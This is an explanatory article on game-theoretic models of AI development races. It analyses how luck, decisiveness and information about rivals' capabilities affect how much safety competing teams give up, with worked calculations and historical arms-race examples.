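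The shape of the distribution of luck also affects what happens when more teams join. In *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020), total effort rises with the number of players if luck follows a uniform or normal distribution, but it can fall if luck has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

In the race, the safety level depends on the same quantity that determines whether total effort rises or falls. Adding teams therefore makes a no-information race more dangerous when the distribution is uniform or normal, but makes no difference when it is exponential. With a heavy-tailed distribution, more teams can make the race safer, because the best team is more likely to be far ahead of the second best.

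For example, suppose that capabilities start at 1 and the chance of a capability above x is 1/x². With an enmity of 1, two teams choose a safety level of about 0.63 and five teams choose about 0.90 (calculation made for this reference). Ryvkin and Drugov point out that the value of inventions has a heavy tail, because most attempts fail and a few succeed spectacularly. That is some reason to take heavy-tailed capabilities seriously, although the value of an invention is not the same as the speed of the team that made it.

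Drugov and Ryvkin's result also requires the players to be equal. If everybody knows that one player is much better, more luck can make both try harder, because without luck the outcome is almost certain and extra effort is pointless. This doesn't affect the no-information race, where no team knows of any advantage.

With private or public information, teams know something about their advantages, so the comparison between capability and luck no longer applies. A different argument shows that the finding still holds in these cases for other distributions (calculation made for this reference). Suppose every capability doubles and every team doubles its safety level in response. All scores double, so the same team wins. Every payoff is proportional to the winner's safety level, so the payoffs double too, and no team gains a reason to change its choice.

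The argument works for any distribution, any number of teams and all three information cases, as long as no safety level has to go above 1. Doubling the differences between teams doubles their safety levels, whether or not they know who is ahead.

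## What happens when luck is added to the race?

Luck makes teams more careful, because a team that skimps on safety can no longer be sure of overtaking its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online 2023, print 2024) keep the original set-up for two teams, except that a higher score now makes winning more likely instead of certain.

### The contest function

A contest function turns the teams' scores into each team's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a logistic one, which depends only on a team's lead in score:

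chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

A team that is behind has a negative lead. The number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead affects the chance of winning. At m = 0, each team is equally likely to win. As m grows towards infinity, even the smallest lead becomes enough to win, as in the original model.

Teams A and B again have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5. If both are fully safe, A leads by 0.3. If B cuts its safety level to 0.6 while A stays fully safe, B leads by 0.1. The table shows how this cut affects B (calculated for this reference).

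| m | B's chance of winning, fully safe | B's chance of winning, safety 0.6 | B's expected utility, fully safe | B's expected utility, safety 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 35% | 55% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 23% | 60% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5% | 73% | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| No luck | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With no luck, the cut turns certain defeat into certain victory, and B gains from it. At m = 4 it still adds 37 percentage points to B's chance of winning, but that no longer makes up for the 40% chance that B's AI causes a disaster. B would gain from a smaller cut at m = 4, but not from any cut at m = 2.

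The function can also be described as a contest in which each team's score gets random luck added to it and the higher total wins. The luck follows a bell-like distribution whose spread is proportional to 1/m, so doubling m halves the spread.

### Why this function?

Emery-Xu and colleagues use a contest function because research involves luck, which they attribute to the search for new ways to combine existing knowledge. Economists often model innovation races between firms this way, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also uses a logistic function.

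Emery-Xu and colleagues choose the logistic form because it makes the size of the lead matter. In their reading, scientists in the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme put speed before safety because they feared a rival might catch up, and this fear depends on how close the rival is.

An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), adds a technical reason for using the difference between two scores. Functions based on their ratio run into division by zero when averaged over capabilities. This makes differences more convenient, but it doesn't show that real races depend on them.

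One objection is that the logistic function doesn't include the decreasing returns one would expect as a team puts more into the same race. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that states care too much about winning such races for this to change their behaviour much, and note that the United States spent over 4% of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966.

They expect m to be low when developing a technology requires searching through many ideas to find one that works, and high when the technology is a new version of something that already exists.

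When m is low, a team may know exactly how capable it is and still lose to a weaker one, so a low m is different from having no information. The no-information race with luck contains both kinds of uncertainty.

### No information

With no information, both teams choose the same safety level, so each wins half the time however much luck there is. The formula s = P/(eR) from the original race still applies, with P = 1/2. Luck changes only R, the extra chance of winning a team gets per unit of safety it gives up.

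With µ = 1 and no luck, cutting safety by 0.01 adds one percentage point to a team's chance of winning. With more luck, the gain falls to 0.66 points at m = 4 and 0.43 at m = 2. The cut adds the same risk of disaster in each case, so teams cut safety less when there is more luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues write the equilibrium as

s = µ / (2e[F(µ) − F(0)]), up to the limit of 1.

Here F is the distribution of a team's capability plus luck, so F(µ) − F(0) is the probability that this sum still lies between 0 and µ.

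This can be made more explicit (calculation made for this reference). R is the average steepness of the contest function over all the gaps that two random capabilities can have. A gap of size d, in either direction, has a probability density of (µ − d)/µ². Averaging over these gaps gives R = 2 ln cosh(mµ/2) / (mµ²), and therefore

s = mµ² / (4e ln cosh(mµ/2)), up to the limit of 1,

where cosh x is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x).

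With µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is zero until m reaches about 2.4. It rises to 25% at m = 4 and 42% at m = 10, and approaches 50% as m grows, which matches the original model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. With no information or private information, risk always increases with m unless risk is zero (Proposition 4). The exception exists because safety has a maximum, so both teams may remain fully safe when there is a little less luck.

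In the no-information case, safety depends on F(µ) − F(0), the probability that a team's score lies between 0 and µ. Luck that moves a score by t pushes a fraction t/µ of capabilities out of this range. A higher m shrinks the effect of luck, so fewer teams leave the range. F(µ) − F(0) then rises towards 1, and safety falls towards µ/(2e), its level without luck.

Luck makes the biggest difference when the teams are very similar. In the original model, two teams with identical capabilities take no precautions at all. When luck is added, they choose a safety level of 2/(em), where e is their enmity. If their enmity is 1, their safety level is 0.5 at m = 4, and they are fully safe at m = 2.

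Even at m = 2, the race is not close to a lottery. If one of two identical teams dropped all its precautions while the other stayed fully safe, the unsafe team would win 88% of the time. But its AI would be certain to cause a disaster, so winning would be worthless. Smaller cuts carry less risk but also improve the chance of winning by less, and at m = 2 none of them is worth making.

With no information, safety is never below either 2/(em) or µ/(2e), so a disaster is possible only if m is above 2/e and µ is below 2e (calculation made for this reference). Either enough luck or a wide enough range of capabilities therefore makes the race safe.

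### Private information

When each team knows its own capability, c, the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues is

s(c) = ∫ F(t)ᵉ dt / F(c)ᵉ, up to the limit of 1,

where the integral covers every t up to c and F(c) stands for the chance that a team with capability c wins.

With an enmity of 1, a team's safety level is the area under the curve F to the left of c, divided by the height of the curve at c. Without luck, F rises in a straight line from 0, so the area is a triangle and the safety level is c/2, as in the original model. Luck gives the curve a long tail on the left, because weak teams sometimes win. This increases the area relative to the height, so teams are more careful. The 2022 draft proves the private half of Proposition 4 by differentiating this formula and showing that safety falls as m rises.

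However, the formula seems to be exact only in the limit without luck. It gives a team's chance of winning as if luck were added to the teams' capabilities, but in the race luck is added to their scores, which are closer together because stronger teams are more careful.

Two identical teams provide a simple check on the formulas (calculation made for this reference). If µ is close to 0, the teams have no private information to learn, so the private-information race and the no-information race are the same. But with an enmity of 1, the no-information formula gives a safety level of 2/m, while the private-information formula gives about 1.39/m.

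Solving the private race numerically gives lower risks than the formula does. The table shows this for µ = 1 and an enmity of 1. The calculations were made for this reference, and the middle column is approximate.

| m | Risk, solved numerically | Risk from the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 23% |
| 4 | 39% | 52% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% |
| No luck | 67% | 67% |

Risk still rises with m in both columns, so the error changes the size of the result but not its direction, at least for these values. The published proof covers only the formula. At every m in the table, private information is also more dangerous than no information, which agrees with another result of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

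Under private information, the weaker team is also the more careless one, so a drawback of luck is that it sometimes lets that team win. Luck doesn't have this drawback when both teams are equally careful.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and an enmity of 1. Without luck, their safety levels are 0.4 and 0.1, the stronger team always wins, and the risk of disaster is 60%. With luck at m = 4, their safety levels are about 0.73 and 0.42, the weaker team wins about 23% of the time, and the risk is 34% (calculation made for this reference). The weaker team's wins account for more than a third of this risk, but the race is still safer because both teams are much more careful.

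With public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that the risk is higher as m approaches infinity than as it approaches 0.

### Does this contradict the original finding?

The original finding is that a higher µ makes the race safer by making capability count for more. A higher m also makes capability count for more, but it makes the race more dangerous. Both results are correct because m and µ change different things.

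The contest function applies to the score, which combines capability and skimping. A lead of 0.1 has the same effect on a team's chance of winning whether it comes from better researchers or from skipped safety tests, so raising m makes both more effective. Raising µ makes differences in capability larger but doesn't change the most a team can gain by skimping.

The original finding about µ still holds when luck is added. In the no-information formula, a higher µ never lowers safety, whatever m is (calculation made for this reference). The 2022 draft reports the same result from simulations of all three information cases, and finds that µ has a larger effect when m is higher.

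The race involves three quantities that can be compared in pairs: the range of capabilities, which is µ; the most a team can gain by skimping on safety, which is 1; and the size of the luck, which is proportional to 1/m.

- **Capability against skimping** is µ.
- **Skimping against luck** is m.
- **Capability against luck** is µ divided by 1/m, or mµ.

The third comparison determines how often the more capable team wins when both teams are equally careful, as they are with no information. People usually mean this comparison when they ask whether skill or luck decides a contest. The table gives the more capable team's chance of winning and the risk of disaster, both calculated for this reference, for an enmity of 1 and no information.

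| What changes | m | µ | More capable team wins | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only µ | 4 | 0.5 | 65% | 42% |
| | 4 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| | 4 | 2 | 85% | 0% |
| Only m | 2 | 1 | 65% | 0% |
| | 4 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| | 10 | 1 | 88% | 42% |
| Both, with mµ = 4 | 2 | 2 | 75% | 0% |
| | 4 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| | 8 | 0.5 | 75% | 62% |

In both the first three rows and the next three, the more capable team's chance of winning rises from 65%. The risk falls from 42% to zero in the first group and rises from zero to 42% in the second. "Skill matters more than luck" describes both changes equally well, so that description isn't enough to judge whether a race has become safer.

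In the last group, the importance of capability relative to luck is the same in every row, but the risk ranges from zero to 62%. The doubling argument from the race without luck explains why. If luck doubles along with the capabilities and safety levels, which halves m, each team's chance of winning stays the same, so the argument still works. Safety levels therefore double while mµ stays the same (calculation made for this reference).

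With luck in the race, making precautions twice as quick no longer has the same effect as doubling the differences between teams. Both changes still double µ, but quicker precautions also halve m, because skimping then saves half as much time while the luck in the research stays the same.

For example, when m = 4 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 42%. If the differences between teams double, µ rises to 1 and the risk falls to 25%. If precautions become twice as quick, µ rises to 1, m falls to 2, and the risk falls to zero. The first change raises the more capable team's chance of winning from 65% to 75%, while the second leaves it unchanged.

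### What teams believe about m

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that m is fixed and that both teams know its value. They acknowledge that m could change as research progresses and that teams might have private views about it. A team that believed m was low might still skimp on safety if it thought its rival believed m was high, because it would expect the rival to skimp.

The teams choose their safety levels before the race is decided, so their choices depend on what they believe about m. Suppose the teams have no information, µ and enmity are both 1, and the true value of m is 2. If both teams know this value, they choose full safety. If both wrongly believe that m is 10, they choose a safety level of 0.58, and the risk of disaster is 42% (calculation made for this reference). Luck affects the race equally in both cases, but it doesn't lower the risk in the second because neither team took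 it into account when choosing its safety level.

Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that if hype leads governments to believe progress on a technology will be rapid and certain when it won't be, they may cut corners on safety for an advantage that doing so can't reliably give them.

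## Does decisiveness raise the danger when one team is ahead?

When both teams know the gap between them, raising decisiveness (m) from a low value makes the race more dangerous, but raising it further can make the race safer again. If the gap is large enough, the risk falls back to zero.

Capabilities can be public information even when the teams are not friendly. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953, which showed each side what the other could do. Good enough spying also gives each side this information.

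The proof for this case compares only the two extremes of m. Both teams are fully safe when m is close to 0, so the proof shows only that a race without luck carries some risk, not what happens between the extremes.

Each team's best safety level depends on the other's, and the resulting equations have no closed-form solution except in the limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore rely on simulations. They report in a footnote that risk rises sharply with m and falls only mildly once m is above 20.

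### Solving the race for a known gap

The equations are simplest when enmity is 1. Losing is then worth nothing, so the earlier formula, s = P/(eR), is exact even if the two teams are not equally careful. With the logistic function, R is m times the team's own chance of winning times its rival's. This gives

s = 1 / (m × rival's chance of winning), up to the limit of 1.

A team is careful when its rival is unlikely to win, and careless when its rival is likely to win.

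Let d be m times the leader's lead in score. The leader's chance of winning is then exp(d) times the runner-up's, and the two safety levels are

m × s(leader) = 1 + exp(d)

m × s(runner-up) = 1 + exp(−d).

The lead in score is the gap in capability minus the difference between the safety levels, so d must also satisfy

d + exp(d) − exp(−d) = mΔ.

The left side always increases with d, so there is only one solution. As long as neither safety level reaches 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − [exp(d) + exp(−d)]/m. If the formula for the leader's safety level gives more than 1, the leader is fully safe and the runner-up's level must be recalculated.

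For example, with a gap of 1 and m = 5, d = 1.36. The leader's safety level is 0.98, the runner-up's is 0.25, and the leader wins 80% of the time. The risk is 17%.

The table, calculated for this reference, shows the risk for other values with enmity fixed at 1. The last column averages over the gaps that arise when capabilities are drawn between 0 and 1.

| m | No gap | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Average, µ = 1 |
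|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| 5 | 60% | 58% | 47% | 17% | 52% |
| 10 | 80% | 76% | 58% | 18% | 66% |
| 20 | 90% | 83% | 59% | 14% | 71% |
| 100 | 98% | 83% | 54% | 5% | 69% |
| No luck | 100% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 67% |

When one team is ahead by any amount, the risk rises and then falls as decisiveness, m, increases. Between equal teams, the risk is 1 − 2/m once m is above 2, so it never falls as m increases.

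The average risk also rises and then falls, peaking at about 71% when m is around 30 before dropping to the original model's 67%. This agrees with the footnote. The fall is small because most of the risk comes from close races, where m has to be very high before the leader benefits.

### Why the risk rises and then falls

The next table follows the two teams when the gap is 1 (calculations made for this reference).

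| m | Leader's safety level | Runner-up's safety level | Runner-up's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 27% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 22% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 20% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 15% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 11% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 5% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 1% | 5% |
| No luck | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

At m = 1, skimping on safety barely changes any team's chance of winning, so no team does it. As m rises, the trailing team starts to skimp. It will probably lose anyway, so it has little to lose by making its own victory more dangerous, while a higher score noticeably improves its odds. At m = 5, the leader is still almost fully safe, and about nine-tenths of the risk comes from cases where the trailing team wins.

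In response, the leader gives up some safety to stay ahead of a rival that has dropped most of its precautions. The leader's safety level falls to 0.90 at m = 10.

Beyond that, the runner-up can no longer rely on luck to win. Even if it took no precautions, its score would only equal that of a fully safe leader, and at m = 100 it wins one race in a hundred. The leader also needs a smaller lead in score to be confident of winning, 0.05 at m = 100 compared with 0.27 at m = 5, and it uses the difference to take more precautions.

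The risk peaks at a higher m in closer races. With an enmity of 1, it peaks when m is about 7.4/Δ, where Δ is the gap, so at about 7 for a gap of 1 and about 37 for a gap of 0.2 (calculation made for this reference). The peak risk is about 1 − 0.81Δ, compared with 1 − Δ when there is no luck. Luck therefore raises it only from 80% to 84% for a gap of 0.2, but from zero to 19% for a gap of 1.

A gap can also make a race dangerous when it would otherwise be safe. At m = 2, equal teams take full precautions, but a team that knows it is behind does not. The runner-up stays fully safe only while

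em ≤ 1 + exp(−mΔ).

The right side is 2 for equal teams and falls towards 1 as the gap grows. So full safety is guaranteed for every gap only if m is at most 1/e, half the limit for equal teams (calculation made for this reference).

### What remains when luck disappears

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, as m approaches infinity, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e, capped at 1, and the runner-up's approaches (1 − e) times the leader's. These limits equal the safety levels in the original model, and the payoffs match too.

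The theorem also helps to choose between the several equilibria of the original model. A race with luck has a single equilibrium for each m. As luck disappears, that equilibrium converges to the safest equilibrium of the original model, which is the one Armstrong and colleagues report.

The runner-up's condition shows why (derivation made for this reference). For any enmity, and as long as its safety level is below 1, it chooses

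s(runner-up) = (1 − e) × s(leader) + (1 + exp(−d))/m.

The first term is the runner-up's payoff if it lets the leader win. The runner-up's safety level is always higher than this, so it always prefers winning to losing. As m grows, the second term disappears, so the runner-up's safety level approaches the first term. If Δ is below e, the leader's lead in score also shrinks to zero, because the leader doesn't give up more safety than it needs to. In the limit the scores are equal, so the safety levels differ by exactly Δ. Both conditions hold only if the leader's safety level is Δ/e.

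The less safe equilibria depended on a careless runner-up that was sure to lose. If luck plays any part in the outcome, the runner-up might win. In the example of teams A and B, where the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the least safe equilibrium has A at a safety level of 0.3 and B at 0. B would then get nothing from its own victory but 0.15 from A's. Once B has some chance of winning, it prefers to be more careful, and that allows A to be more careful as well.

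The table shows how A and B approach the limit (calculations made for this reference).

| m | A's safety level | B's safety level | A's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 67% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 76% | 41% |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 86% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 98% | 46% |
| No luck | 0.60 | 0.30 | 100% | 40% |

The race between A and B is more dangerous when luck plays a small part than when it plays none, so the original model doesn't give their worst case. The race is much safer when luck plays a large part.

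### Public or private information, without luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues also ask whether it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities. They start with the race without luck, and state that public information is riskier than private information when

µ > ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e).

The cube looks like a mistake. For two teams and µ of at least e + 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a private risk of (e + 1)²/(3µ²) and a public risk of 1 − µ/(3e) + (µ − e)³/(3eµ²). Setting the second above the first and multiplying by 3eµ² removes every power of µ except the first, which leaves

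µ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e).

With a square in place of the cube, the condition matches the 2013 formulas (calculation made for this reference). If e is above about 0.62, this threshold is below e + 1, where a different private formula applies. The threshold there is

µ = e / (1 − ((1 − e)/(1 + e))^(1/3)).

| Enmity | µ above which public information is riskier | Threshold as printed |
|---|---|---|
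| 0.25 | 2.17 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.42 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 2.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The printed condition therefore overstates the range over which public information is safer. The error is largest at high enmity, where the true threshold is low and the printed one is high.

For their main comparison, Emery-Xu and colleagues use an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, as in the third row of the table. In an August 2023 manuscript, they label the limit in the figure for this comparison as the point where private and public safety are equal. Both risks are about 49% there (calculation made for this reference), so any difference between them in the figure must come from luck.

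### Public or private information, with luck

In that figure, private information is more dangerous than public information when m is below 6 and less dangerous when m is above 6. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that revealing capabilities is better than keeping them private in less decisive races. They suggest openness seems to help at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology.

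The argument rests on two effects of learning about a rival. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut safety sharply. When m is very high, the second effect outweighs the first. As m falls, teams that know they are close quickly become more careful, because a small advantage in score no longer decides the race. With private information, a weak team doesn't know whether its rival is strong or weak, and it responds more slowly to the fall in m.

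To support this, "Racing to the Precipice" argues that the chance of winning is more sensitive to m when scores are nearly equal. But the expression it gives is the sensitivity to a team's own score, which is m/4 in a tie. When scores are equal, changing m has no direct effect on the chance of winning, which is 50% for each team whatever m is. The argument about incentives still makes sense, but it is only a rough guide to which kind of race is safer overall.

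The bigger problem is that the comparison uses the published formula for the private risk, which seems to overstate it. The table compares the public risk with the earlier private figures for µ = 1 and an enmity of 1 (calculated for this reference).

| m | Public risk | Private risk, solved numerically | Private risk, published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 4% | 23% |
| 4 | 43% | 39% | 52% |
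| 10 | 66% | 60% | 64% |
| No luck | 67% | 67% | 67% |

According to the published formula, private information is more dangerous at m = 2 and m = 4, and public information is more dangerous at m = 10, the same switch as in the figure. According to the numerical solution, public information is more dangerous at every m in the table except the last, where the two are equal.

The same thing happens with the figure's own values. At m = 4, the safety levels that Emery and colleagues list in the 2022 draft imply a risk of 36% with private information and 31% with public information. Solving both races again for this reference also gives 31% for the public race, but only about 22% for the private race.

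We can also expect this at low m without relying on numerical approximation. A team has the strongest motive to skimp on safety when it knows it is as far behind as possible, which can happen when information is public. When information is private, even the weakest team has some hope that its rival is weak too, so it has more to lose by skimping. As m rises from 0, risk therefore always appears first in the public race, whatever µ and enmity are (calculation made for this reference). In the figure's case, the public race stops being perfectly safe at m = 1.3 and the private race at about 1.6.

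Public information can still be safer when µ and enmity are both low, as in the original model. With µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer without luck, and therefore also when m is high enough. At low m the order reverses, because the private race stays perfectly safe up to about m = 2.9 and the public race only up to 2.2. This switch is in the opposite direction to the one in the figure.

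So this model only weakly supports the advice to reveal capabilities when progress is uncertain. If there is enough luck, both kinds of race are safe and revealing capabilities makes no difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against changing one's views too much because of any single model, including theirs.

The claim that having no information is safest has better support. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that having no information is safer than having private information. For the comparison with public information, the 2022 draft gives graphs for a few extreme values of enmity and µ instead of a proof.

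### Historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of information with four cases that differ in the size of the gap and in whether the other side knew about it.

- **A large gap, hidden.** In the 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's stock of long-range missiles. The United States believed it was far behind and built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.
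- **A large gap, known.** Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons accept that they are behind and do not race. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build a bomb but chose not to run the risk.
- **A small gap, known.** The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, led the United States to speed up its own delayed programme. It launched a satellite four months later.
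- **A small gap, hidden.** South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979. Its rivals did not know how far it had come, and no race followed.

These cases fit the idea that rivals race harder when they know they are close than when they know one is far ahead. They are weaker evidence about safety, because they mostly show how fast states built weapons, not how many precautions they skipped. The missile case also involves a false belief about the rival, while teams in the model may be uncertain but are never deceived. None of the four cases allows a comparison between a more decisive race and a less decisive one.

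Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. Spending rose to 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, and the Trinity test, the first atomic bomb explosion, went ahead despite Teller's fears.

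The model predicts this if m rose while the teams were close or did not know how far apart they were. But the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which would have raised enmity at about the same time, so the two causes can't be separated in this case.

The atomic bomb case also doesn't show what decisiveness does when the gap is known to be large, since American officials did not know how far behind Germany was. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail, which suggests how much that knowledge could have changed.

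## Does the result hold when chances depend on ratios of performance?

The result holds if skimping on safety multiplies a team's speed, because the race is then the logistic race in different units. If skimping raises speed in some other way, the two kinds of race differ, most of all when luck plays a large part.

### Ratios and differences

In the ratio form of a contest, each contestant's chance of winning is its performance to the power r, divided by the sum of the same quantity over everybody. With two contestants whose performances are x₁ and x₂,

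chance of the first = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ).

The economist Gordon Tullock used this formula in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win a favour such as a monopoly. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe the exponent r as a measure of noise. As with m in the logistic race, luck matters less when r is higher.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that economists had ignored a second family of formulas, including the logistic function, in which success depends on the difference between performances. The table shows the chances under each form for a contestant that doubles its performance and for one that does nothing (calculated for this reference).

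| Contestant's performance | Rival's performance | Chance, ratio form (r = 1) | Chance, difference form (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, doubled from 1 | 1 | 67% | 73% |
| 20, doubled from 10 | 10 | 67% | over 99.99% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 27% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0.005% |

Doubling a contestant's performance multiplies its odds of winning by 2ʳ in the ratio form, whatever its starting level, while in the difference form the effect depends on that level. A contestant that does nothing is certain to lose in the ratio form if its rival does anything, but still has some chance of winning in the difference form.

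Hirshleifer thought this last point counted against the ratio form. If both sides invest nothing, the smallest investment by either raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so peace can never be an equilibrium. Surrender can't be one either. With the logistic function, both are possible. In one of his examples, m is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side invests about 66, and the second invests nothing but still has a 6.7% chance of winning.

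Jack Hirshleifer suggested that the ratio form suits battles on an open field with full information, and that the difference form suits conflicts where the losers can find refuge, information is poor and the victors are tired.

In an AI race, full safety is the equivalent of peace, and whether it can last under the ratio form depends on what "performance" means. If a team's chance of winning depended on the ratio of the teams' *skimping* on safety, full safety could never last, for Hirshleifer's reason. Two equal teams with an enmity of 1 and r = 1 would each choose a safety level of 2/3 (calculation made for this reference). But a team that takes every precaution still makes progress, only more slowly. If performance means speed, it never falls to zero, and the ratio form allows full safety.

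### When skimping multiplies speed

Let v be a team's speed with no precautions, and suppose that full skimping makes a team b times faster than full precautions. The simplest rule is that each further cut in safety multiplies speed by the same factor:

speed = v × b⁻ˢ.

With b = 2, a fully safe team moves at half its top speed, and a team with a safety level of 0.5 moves at about 71% of its top speed.

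The first team's odds of winning are the ratio of the two speeds to the power r. The logarithm of the odds is then

r ln b × [ln(v₁/v₂)/ln b − (s₁ − s₂)].

In the logistic race, the logarithm of the odds is m × [Δ − (s₁ − s₂)]. The two expressions are the same if

m = r ln b and Δ = ln(v₁/v₂)/ln b.

So every result about the logistic race also applies to the ratio race (calculation made for this reference). Jia and colleagues give the general result that the ratio and logistic forms are the same up to a logarithm. A gap of 1 still means that the leader with full precautions is as fast as the runner-up with none.

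Suppose two teams have top speeds of 3 and 2, b is 2, r is 5 and enmity is 1. Then m is about 3.47 and the gap is about 0.58. If each team knows the other's speed, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.84 and the runner-up 0.44, and the risk of disaster is 30%.

The original finding carries over too. The range µ becomes ln(fastest possible speed/slowest possible speed)/ln b, so a fourfold range of speeds with b = 2 gives µ = 2. A wider range still makes the race safer. A smaller b raises µ and lowers m, as quicker precautions do in the logistic race. A higher r raises only m, and as r grows towards infinity, the race approaches the original race, which has no luck.

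The ratio form changes how an advance that reaches every team affects the risk. In the original model, such an advance leaves the risk unchanged if it adds the same amount to every team's capability. In the ratio form, it must multiply every team's speed by the same factor to have no effect on the risk. Adding the same amount to every speed brings the teams closer together. If teams with speeds of 3 and 2 both gain 3, their speeds become 6 and 5, the gap falls to 0.26 and the risk rises from 30% to 40% (calculation made for this reference). A published method that helps slow teams proportionally more would therefore make the race more dangerous.

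### The patent race

The ratio form with r = 1 arises naturally from a memoryless patent race, in which a team's chance of making the discovery tomorrow depends on its current speed and not on how long it has been working. If one team works twice as fast as another, it finishes first two times out of three.

Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, identified conditions under which patent races and research tournaments have the same incentives as Tullock's contest. In a research tournament, the firm with the best idea wins. If every idea is equally likely to be the best, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the ideas.

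Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this paper to support using a contest function for technology races. But the equivalence is with the ratio form, and they use the logistic form, so the paper supports their choice only if skimping on safety multiplies speed.

Two equal teams choose a safety level of 2/(em) in the logistic race, which here becomes 2/(e r ln b). They skimp on safety only when r ln b is above 2/e. In the patent race with an enmity of 1, neither team skimps unless skimping would make it more than about 7.4 times faster. With an enmity of 0.5, the threshold is about 55 times (calculations made for this reference).

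These numbers are surprisingly high, again because a careless victory is worth little. For example, if skimping makes a team five times faster, a team that cuts its safety level to 0.5 beats a fully safe rival 69% of the time, but its payoff still falls from 0.5 to about 0.35.

Several models of AI races use one of the two parts of this set-up. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that ignore safety develop AI faster by a fixed factor, which is the b used here. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market in proportion to their speed, which is the ratio rule with r = 1. Neither paper gives an empirical estimate of b, and *To regulate or not* uses a model because there isn't enough data on such races.

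Patent races also resemble AI races in that the loser can still benefit. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) gives the losing firm a positive payoff because patents protect inventions imperfectly and the loser can imitate. This payoff corresponds to an enmity below 1.

### Discoveries that take many steps

Speed counts for little in a memoryless race because one lucky day is enough to win. Doraszelski (2003) criticises these models because the knowledge a firm has built up plays no strategic role. His example is the race to sequence the human genome, which Celera Genomics entered as the underdog. The publicly funded Human Genome Project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 and sped up sharply in 1999, but Celera still completed a draft first, in 2000. According to Doraszelski, the existing models could not explain this pattern. Luck can explain an underdog's victory, but a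 model in which each team chooses only once cannot show how teams react to each other during the race.

A simple extension of the model adds accumulated progress but doesn't let teams react to it. The project is split into several equal steps, each taking a random, memoryless amount of time, and the first team to finish them all wins. Luck on different steps partly cancels out, so the faster team wins more reliably. The table gives the exponent r that has the same effect when the teams are nearly level. It also gives the speed-up that skimping must exceed before two equal teams with an enmity of 1 start to skimp (calculations made for this reference).

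| Steps | Equivalent r | Speed-up (b) at which skimping starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

So the reassuring threshold of 7.4 applies to projects that depend on a single breakthrough. With 20 steps and a speed-up of 2, the teams choose a safety level of about 0.58, and the risk of disaster is 42%.

In Tullock's own contest, where players spend money to win a prize, an exponent r as high as 5 would rule out an equilibrium in which two equal players each spend the same fixed amount. Each would have to spend r/4 of the prize's value, which is more than half the prize once r is above 2. Each can expect to win only half, so each would rather drop out. The AI race avoids this problem because a team that loses is no worse off for having skimped on safety.

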